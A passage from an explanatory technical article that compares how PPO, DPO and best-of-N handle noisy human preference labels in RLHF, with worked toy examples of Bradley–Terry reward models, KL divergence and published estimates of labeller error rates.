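# Noisy human preference labels in RLHF: how PPO, DPO and best-of-N compare on robustness and KL divergence

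## What are PPO, DPO and best-of-N, and how do they use human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A procedure then uses many thousands of these choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the idea to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and later work has largely kept the same method.

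The three main procedures for using human preferences are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO and best-of-N both rely on a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses from pairs that labellers have compared. PPO trains the language model to write responses that score well. Best-of-N draws several responses from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Labellers often pick the worse response or disagree about which is worse, and a bad pick affects the final output in a different way under each procedure.

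Preference labels are no longer the only source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a second family of methods, for mathematics and code, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the tests. Tone, politeness and creativity can't be checked this way. For such qualities, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out.

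### From a prompt to a preference pair

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who is about to go on his first proper date. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

A pretrained model can only continue text, so the first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers supplied by people. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and their fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The fine-tuned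 model usually serves as the reference model, which stays fixed so that researchers can measure later drift from it. The copy that continues to change is called the policy, a term for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

A labeller then compares two summaries of the beach post. One mentions a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring. The other mentions a first-ever date, the bicycles and his nerves. Suppose the labeller picks the second. The dataset now has another entry, containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It doesn't include how close the call was or whether the labeller was tired.

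Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues saved labelling time by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. But if a labeller mistakenly ranks the best of nine responses last, that one error reverses eight pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

A pick is a fact about two responses, while PPO and best-of-N need a number for one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a pick depends only on the difference between two scores:

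P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The model therefore allows for only one kind of inconsistency, in which labellers often pick the worse response when two responses are close and rarely when they are far apart. Careless errors, such as clicking the wrong button, are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones. Their frequency is the flip rate ε, the probability that a label is reversed. The model also assumes that all labellers share one hidden score, which Liu and colleagues single out as doubtful because people differ in expertise, attention and values.

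To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the pairs with a logistic loss. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l,

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Suppose the model currently scores the cycling summary 1 point above the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with this ranking and 1.31 if the label is reversed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes the score gap toward its label with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.27 for the label that agrees and 0.73 for the reversed one. Labels that contradict the model therefore have a larger effect, which helps correct the model's mistakes but also makes it more vulnerable to wrong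 labels.

Liu and colleagues note that, if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. They also note that comparisons between pairs determine only differences in score, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

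### KL divergence

Both PPO and DPO weigh reward against distance from the reference model, and the measure of distance is KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and ρ(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

K = the average of log(π(y) / ρ(y)) over responses y that the policy itself writes

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A toy version of the beach post makes this concrete. Imagine that only three summaries are possible, a vague one, a fair one and a good one, and that the reference model writes them with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After some tuning, the policy writes them with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The three contributions to K are

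- vague: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.60) = −0.21
- fair: 0.38 × log(0.38/0.30) = 0.09
- good: 0.34 × log(0.34/0.10) = 0.42

and K is about 0.30 nats. An untouched policy has K = 0. A policy that always writes the good summary has K = log 10, or 2.30.

KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's own responses. It rises little when the policy stops writing a response that the reference model often writes. It rises a lot when the policy constantly writes a response that the reference model rarely writes, and it becomes infinite if the reference model never writes that response. The increase needed to reach good responses therefore depends on coverage, which is the probability the reference model gives them to begin with. Coverage is 0.10 in the toy example and may be far lower for a hard prompt.

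A real post has too many possible summaries to list, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log ratios. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

### The objective and its solution

The standard goal of preference tuning is to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × K

The KL weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. In the toy example, let the vague summary score 0, the fair one 1 and the good one 2, and set β to 1. The reference model averages 0.50 and has no KL penalty. A policy that always writes the good summary gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, so its total is −0.30, which is lower than the untuned reference model's.

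The best policy lies between the two, and it has an exact formula:

q(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and normalise. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of the reward in the objective, and the terms in ρ cancel, leaving

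β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the optimum. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the same argument line by line.

For the beach post, the formula gives these optimal policies:

| KL weight β | Vague | Fair | Good | Expected reward | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
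| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Reward always rises as β falls, and there would be little reason to keep β high if the scores were accurate. But the scores come from a reward model, so researchers also call them the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. For Ziegler and colleagues, the KL term also had to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only the style of a continuation. Optimising too far can raise the proxy reward while true quality falls, which the literature calls overoptimisation.

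### PPO

The formula for q is exact but unusable as it stands, because Z is a sum over every possible text. PPO is a way of approaching q by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, with simulated robots and Atari games in mind. For a language model one round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy.
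2. Score each whole response with the reward model, and subtract β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability.
3. Compare the result with a forecast from another network, the value model. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for responses that did better than expected.
4. Change the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Take several passes over the batch.
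5. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for 2 million sampled responses. The reward model scores every response in place of human labellers, who take part only if the researchers pause to collect fresh comparisons, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs.

"Proximal" refers to a limit in step 4. PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round. Once the ratio between them has moved by more than, say, 20% in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with a 20% limit and −0.39 without any limit.

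This brake limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty in step 2 limits how far it ends up from the reference model. Without the penalty, many small steps can still take the policy far from that model.

β also does not fix the KL divergence, K, in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of K. In some experiments, they instead aimed for a chosen K by raising β by up to 2% per step when K was above the target and lowering it when K was below, much as a KL budget (a cap on the divergence allowed) would target K directly.

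PPO takes a lot of memory to run because, by Wang and colleagues' count, it keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs only two of those four models. Given a prompt, it draws N responses from the reference model, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It trains only the reward model, but it uses more compute at inference because every answer requires N samples.

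With N = 4 in the toy example, best-of-N returns the good summary whenever it appears at least once in four draws, which happens 34% of the time. It returns the fair summary 53% of the time and the vague one 13%. The average reward is 1.21, compared with 0.50 for a single draw.

Although no weights have changed, the procedure as a whole is a new distribution over responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula from Stiennon and colleagues:

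K = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. Ties are common in the toy example, where the true figure for N = 4 is 0.52. Drift grows very slowly as N increases, and N controls drift as β does in PPO.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or shrinking them all towards zero doesn't change which response it picks. PPO is also sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores, because it weighs them against β × K. An error in the reward model that shrinks the gaps without changing the order therefore changes what PPO optimises for but not which response best-of-N picks.

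### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective and the same formula for q, and turn the formula round. PPO and best-of-N go from rewards to a policy. But the formula ties the two together so tightly that one can also read a reward off a policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

Any policy π is optimal for this reward. The obstacle is still Z, which nobody can compute. Bradley–Terry, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so β log Z drops out when one subtracts. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

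loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β log(π(l)/ρ(l)) )

The quantity β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) is the implicit reward. In the toy example, the vague, fair and good summaries have original scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their implicit rewards under the optimal policy are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the original score by 0.77, which is log Z, so the differences between them are unchanged.

In practice, DPO involves collecting preference pairs, ideally sampled from the reference model, and then training the policy on them with this loss, as one would train a classifier. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The weight on a pair is σ of the difference between the rejected response's implicit reward and the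 preferred one's (rejected minus preferred), so pairs whose implicit rewards are currently in the wrong order count most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. If the available pairs came from another model, they advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first and using the result as the reference model.

DPO and PPO share an objective, and they would produce the same policy given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and preferences that follow Bradley–Terry. Real training meets none of these conditions. DPO also never samples from the policy during training, which is directly relevant to noise. K is an average over responses the policy generates, while the DPO loss contains log ratios only for responses in the dataset. DPO training therefore does not measure K, and β controls drift only indirectly.

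### The gold-reward experiment

It is hard to tell whether tuning has worked when people are the judges. Their labels are expensive, and when a policy's score rises but some labellers dislike the result, either the reward model or the labellers may be wrong. Researchers get around this by simulating the labellers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier that rated the sentiment of a text, and their simulated labeller always chose the option with the higher rating. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked almost as well as the classifier itself.

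The usual form of the experiment comes from Gao and colleagues. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this gold model to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which produced 100,000 labels, and held back a tenth of the labels for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the output with the gold model. The gold reward plays no part in the optimization, but the researchers can measure it at any point.

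Their labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold reward always won. The proxies' errors therefore came from having too few parameters or too little data. To study label noise, researchers can flip a known share of the gold labels before training the proxy, then use the gold reward to measure the damage. But the gold model also learned from human labels, including their mistakes, so a high gold reward only means agreement with that model. This is mostly good enough for comparing methods under controlled noise, but it cannot show how wrong real labellers are.

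### Where a wrong label enters

If the labeller had picked the worse summary of the beach post, the mistake would first affect the reward model that PPO and best-of-N use. That model is trained on all the pairs, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh the mistake. If they don't, the model learns a general tendency, perhaps giving slightly higher scores to any summary that leaves out how the writer feels, including summaries no labeller saw.

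PPO then acts on that tendency in every round. It samples new responses, and those that score higher because of the error get a positive advantage and become more common in the next round. The policy can end up writing responses that were rare in the reference model and absent from the labelled data, where the reward model has had the least correction. Best-of-N uses the same faulty scores, but only to choose among N responses from the reference model. The error never enters the language model's weights, so replacing the reward model removes its effect.

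Say that enough wrong labels have swapped the scores of the fair summary and the good one. The policy that PPO aims for at β = 1 now writes the fair summary 72% of the time and the good one 9%, and its true expected reward drops from 1.06 to 0.89. Best-of-4 drops from 1.21 to 0.98. Both remain above the 0.50 of the reference model, since the faulty scores still put the vague summary last. (The two methods sit at different values of K here, so the figures do not rank them.)

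In DPO, the wrong label directly updates the language model, making the worse summary more likely relative to the better one, with no reward model to average out the mistake first. Other pairs can still outweigh it, but only through their own updates to the policy's weights. The weighting that keeps DPO from degenerating also gives a wrong label more influence once the policy has learned the correct ranking. If the policy puts the better summary 1 point ahead in implicit reward, a reversed label on that pair pushes 2.7 times as hard as a correct one. The reward model's loss has the same property, but its updates change a score rather than the probability of the text.

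## How often are preference labels wrong, and in what ways?

Researchers usually rely on one of two figures for label noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of wrong preference pairs at 20–40%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, wrote that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. Both figures summarise older measurements, most of which measured disagreement rather than error.

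Gao, Alon and Metzler, of Google, list noise rates of 19–37% for people, 15% to just over 41% for AI judges (language models asked to compare two answers), and 21–37% for reward models. The range for people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions called MT-bench. On the first turn, pairs of participants picked the same winner 81% of the time, excluding ties. When ties were counted as a separate verdict, they agreed 63% of the time. The 19% and 37% are the corresponding rates of disagreement, which don't measure how often either person was wrong.

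### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators each miss it 20% of the time, independently of each other. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. For any two annotators with the same error rate ε,

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

By this formula, 81% agreement on MT-bench corresponds to an error rate of about 11% per person.

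The formula depends heavily on the assumption that annotators err independently. Two annotators who each err on 20% of pairs agree on every pair if they make the same mistakes, and on only 60% if they never err on the same one. Uneven difficulty also raises agreement. If annotators get the obvious half of the pairs right and independently miss 40% of the other half, the average error rate is still 20%, but agreement is 76%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 14%. Shared tastes raise agreement too, since two people who both favour longer answers will agree on the longer one whether or not it is better. An error rate derived from agreement is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided the pairs have right answers.

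### Measurements on people

The 60–75% range mixes two kinds of task. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on such choices. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four responses, but it would be only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two.

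Stiennon and colleagues used two-way choices. Excluding pairs where either person was indifferent, their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also cites 73% agreement between annotators for general instructions. If errors are independent, 73% agreement means each person is wrong about 16% of the time.

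Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which allows a rough check on whether errors are independent. If all errors were independent and the researchers themselves erred 16% of the time, agreement should have risen to 78%. The observed figure is close, but this check can't detect a taste that researchers and labellers share. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked, although people can also be talked into agreeing.

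Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their gold labels to imitate human annotators. Two annotators with that error rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, so these simulated labellers were probably noisier than the labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to their own past ChatGPT questions. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The worked example also has 68% agreement, so these people may have departed from their own settled view about one time in five. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be second-round ties.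 A retest also can't reveal a bias that someone brings to both sessions.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their choices by having 50 participants compare pairs of AI responses. On one trial in five, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked for their reasons. Participants failed to object on 91% of these 200 trials. This casts doubt on using written justifications to check labels, though it provides little evidence of how often the first choice was wrong. The same participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, on only 56% of pairs. Anthropic's own researchers had matched 63%.

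Experts, whose labels are usually treated as the truth, also disagree with each other. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. Jha then kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On these pairs, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Since this selection favours easy pairs, 9.2% is probably a low estimate of how often the groups choose opposite winners. It is an error rate for the crowdworkers only if we assume the experts are right.

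Reported agreement is far higher for some published datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for its 40,476 pairs. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. But the researchers collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. With five annotators and a two-way choice, at least three always agree, even if all five choose at random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series. The comparison isn't exact, because HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately. A high kappa after filtering shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but it is almost no evidence of how accurate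 the annotators were.

### AI judges and reward models against people

When an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either may be wrong. If people err on 20% of pairs, a perfect judge would match 80% of their labels, and a judge that independently errs 20% of the time would match 68%. The rates for AI judges and reward models in the Google table therefore partly reflect human mistakes.

Disagreement rates between human and model judges also depend on how researchers handle close comparisons. In 2023, GPT-4 matched the votes of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, on 87% of pairs without ties, and disagreed on the other 13%. The researchers had shown GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed, which removed many of the hardest cases. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 with one random order per pair, and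 the model called only 4.25% of comparisons ties. Among clear verdicts, it agreed with the human winner on 2,298 pairs and reversed the human choice on 1,102, or 32%. The change in procedure may explain most of the gap between 13% and 32%, though smaller differences in quality between newer models would also widen it.

AI judges do worse on personal questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that could see the user's stored memories predicted the user's clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Users were 74% consistent on clear preferences, so their inconsistency can't explain all of the shortfall.

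LLM judges also differ in which people they agree with. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that a GPT-4 pipeline matched trained experts on 64% of 209 pairs but outside annotators on only 44%. Jha found the opposite in three open-weight models, which matched crowd annotators 4 to 7 percentage points more often than experts. A judge's rate of agreement with humans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who labeled the pairs.

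### Estimates for public datasets

Most public datasets have one label per pair, so nobody can compute agreement. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead ran Cleanlab, a tool that trains a classifier on the data and flags labels that its predictions contradict. They report these shares of flagged entries:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
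|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The last two figures seem too high to be flip rates. If a share ε of labels were random flips, no model could match more than 1 − ε of fresh labels on average. Yet one reward model in the Google table disagreed with SHP, a set of preferences from online forums, on only 26.3% of pairs, and AI judges disagreed with HH-RLHF on roughly 30%, so random flips are unlikely to be more common than that. One possible reason for the higher figures is that Pan and colleagues treat each response separately. A good answer that lost to a better one carries a low label, and a classifier given only that answer may flag the label as a mistake.

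Many labels can also be wrong when the figure is low. A consistent bias is easy to predict, so the classifier learns it and doesn't flag the labels it affects. Wu recalls that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and that people found the bug only by reading the data months after its release.

### Kinds of noise

A single noise rate doesn't specify which labels are wrong. In the definitions below, we assume for now that a gold reward exists, and d is the gold reward of the better response minus that of the worse one.

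*Random flips* reverse the correct label with the same probability, the flip rate ε, on every pair. For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is Canberra and the other is Sydney. The labeller knows the answer is Canberra but clicks on Sydney by accident.

*Bradley–Terry noise* makes a label wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d/T)), where d is the reward gap between the two responses and T is a temperature. Gao, Alon and Metzler raise T to get noisier labels. Errors are more likely when the gap is small. For example, if two summaries of the same Reddit post differ only in that one mentions the writer's nerves, the labeller could easily choose either.

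*Gaussian error* affects the scores instead of the choice. The judge scores each response at its gold reward plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s, then picks the higher score. The label is wrong with probability Φ(−d / (s√2)), where d is the gap in gold reward between the two responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a reward model gives 6.5 to an essay worth 6.0 and 6.2 to an essay worth 6.4, so the worse essay wins. The pattern of wrong labels is close to Bradley–Terry noise, but a fixed reward model repeats its error on the same text, so scoring it again doesn't help.

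*Prompt-dependent noise* has a different scale for each prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, define it by replacing T with a number q that depends on the prompt. Two replies to a question about inheritance tax may differ in quality as much as the replies "Canberra" and "Sydney" do, but a labeller with no legal training can barely tell which is better. Only the ratio d/q can be inferred from labellers' choices, so a pair close in quality on an easy prompt can look the same as a pair far apart in quality on a hard one.

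*Systematic bias* favours a feature that the gold reward doesn't value. In 2023 the MT-bench researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy before the original. AI judges often preferred the longer answers, even though they contained nothing new. Labellers can also be biased towards agreement. For example, when a user insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a labeller might prefer a friendly response that agrees over one that corrects the claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists a preference for fluent wrong answers.

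These are the chances of a wrong label under each kind of noise, for gold-reward gaps of three sizes:

| Kind of noise | d = 0.2 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, ε = 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry, T = 1 | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Gaussian error, s = 1 | 44% | 24% | 2% |
| Hard prompt, q = 3 | 48% | 42% | 27% |
| Bonus of 1.5 for length, worse response longer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

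Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, combine several of these. In their model, a person picks a given response with a Bradley–Terry probability p, and the label is then reversed with a probability ε that varies from pair to pair. The recorded label therefore favours that response with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). They estimate ε from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap in implicit reward between them.

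Most of the evidence suggests that labels are noisier on close pairs. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement between researchers fell from about 80% on the easiest comparisons to 65% on the hardest, and the retest showed a similar drop for slight preferences. On MT-bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models' win rates grew. However, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers differed at about the same rate, 48–51%, whether the two models were close or far apart. These results may be compatible, because the gap between two models' averages is a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers, and MT-bench included some very weak models.

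Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random flips and Bradley–Terry noise, because those errors point in different directions, but it doesn't remove bias. Careless labelling may also introduce bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of harmful content, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

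### Disagreement that is not error

One prompt in MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response covers six factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, but a reader in a hurry will choose differently from one who wants help deciding. In HelpSteer2, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes itself as a robust database, and the other prints only a command prompt. Here the annotators may disagree about what the user asked for.

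Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where all the preferences were ties or slight. These rates alone don't show that people want different things. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and if each erred independently 12% of the time, there would be some disagreement on 40% of pairs. The evidence that tastes differ comes from the examples. The necklace pair, for instance, is hard to explain as an annotator's mistake. The researchers judged that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% and 24%. These proportions are approximate, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately on how to classify them.

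When users disagree, a single gold reward can misdescribe all of them. Suppose 60% of users firmly want the short necklace answer and 40% firmly want the long one. Using the majority label treats the 40% as noise. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the labels puts the short answer 0.41 points ahead, a weak preference that no user holds.

With three responses, giving each a single score may not reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose one reader ranks them, from best to worst, as brief, funny, thorough. A second ranks them funny, thorough, brief, and a third ranks them thorough, brief, funny. Two of the three readers prefer brief to funny, two prefer funny to thorough, and two prefer thorough to brief. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three majority preferences, even though every label accurately reports what the reader wants.

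Retesting annotators after three days helps to separate taste from carelessness, because a real preference should persist, but it can't separate taste from a different reading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators asked which response is more helpful, where one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could pass a retest. If they would agree once the word was defined, the question should be made clearer, but people who want different answers need different rewards.

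## What does label noise do to a reward model?

Whether wrong labels distort a reward model depends more on their pattern than on their number. Bradley–Terry assumes that labellers often misjudge close pairs and rarely misjudge clear ones. Errors that fit this pattern make the scores less precise, but more labels bring them back to the right values. Random flips on top of these errors bias the scores, and more labels don't correct the bias.

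### Noise that Bradley–Terry already models

When one response is 1 point better than another in gold reward, labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer it 73% of the time, so 27% of the labels on such pairs are wrong. The reward model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability matches this observed frequency, which happens at the correct score gap of 1. The wrong labels make the size of the gap measurable. If the better response always won, the loss would keep falling as the two scores moved apart, and no finite gap would minimise it.

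*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that this pattern can arise without careless annotators. In its derivation, every annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the population's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

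Labellers can also follow the same pattern with more noise. At a temperature T of 2, the fitted reward model halves every reward gap between responses. This only rescales the rewards, so halving the KL weight β cancels the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested Bradley–Terry noise on its own. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and sampled up to 300,000 labels from the probabilities its scores implied, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. They then trained proxy reward models on increasing numbers of labels, M, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with each proxy. With noiseless labels, this peak rose in line with √log M. With noisy labels, the same kind of curve fit slightly less well, with an R² of 0.951 instead of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. They suspect that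 the noisy runs need more labels before the errors average out.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

In the model of Xu and colleagues, flips come after a Bradley–Terry choice. If the better response wins with probability p before any flips, and every label has the same flip rate ε, its probability of winning in the dataset is

p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 0.9, the true gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With a flip rate of 25%, p' is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.70, and a reward model that matches this frequency has a gap of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula and calls the change in log-odds a bias.

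Subtracting one half from both sides gives p' − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the better response still gets most of the labels as long as ε is below one half. When the true reward gap is small, the fitted gap is about 1 − 2ε times as large. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, because p' cannot exceed 1 − ε, which caps the fitted gap at log((1 − ε)/ε).

| True gap | Fitted gap, ε = 10% | Fitted gap, ε = 25% | Fitted gap, ε = 40% |
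|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2.2 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

### The tuned policy with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the reward model can learn these fitted gaps precisely. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective depends on the reward only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by 1 − 2ε has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of ε = 25%, this doubles the effective β and keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

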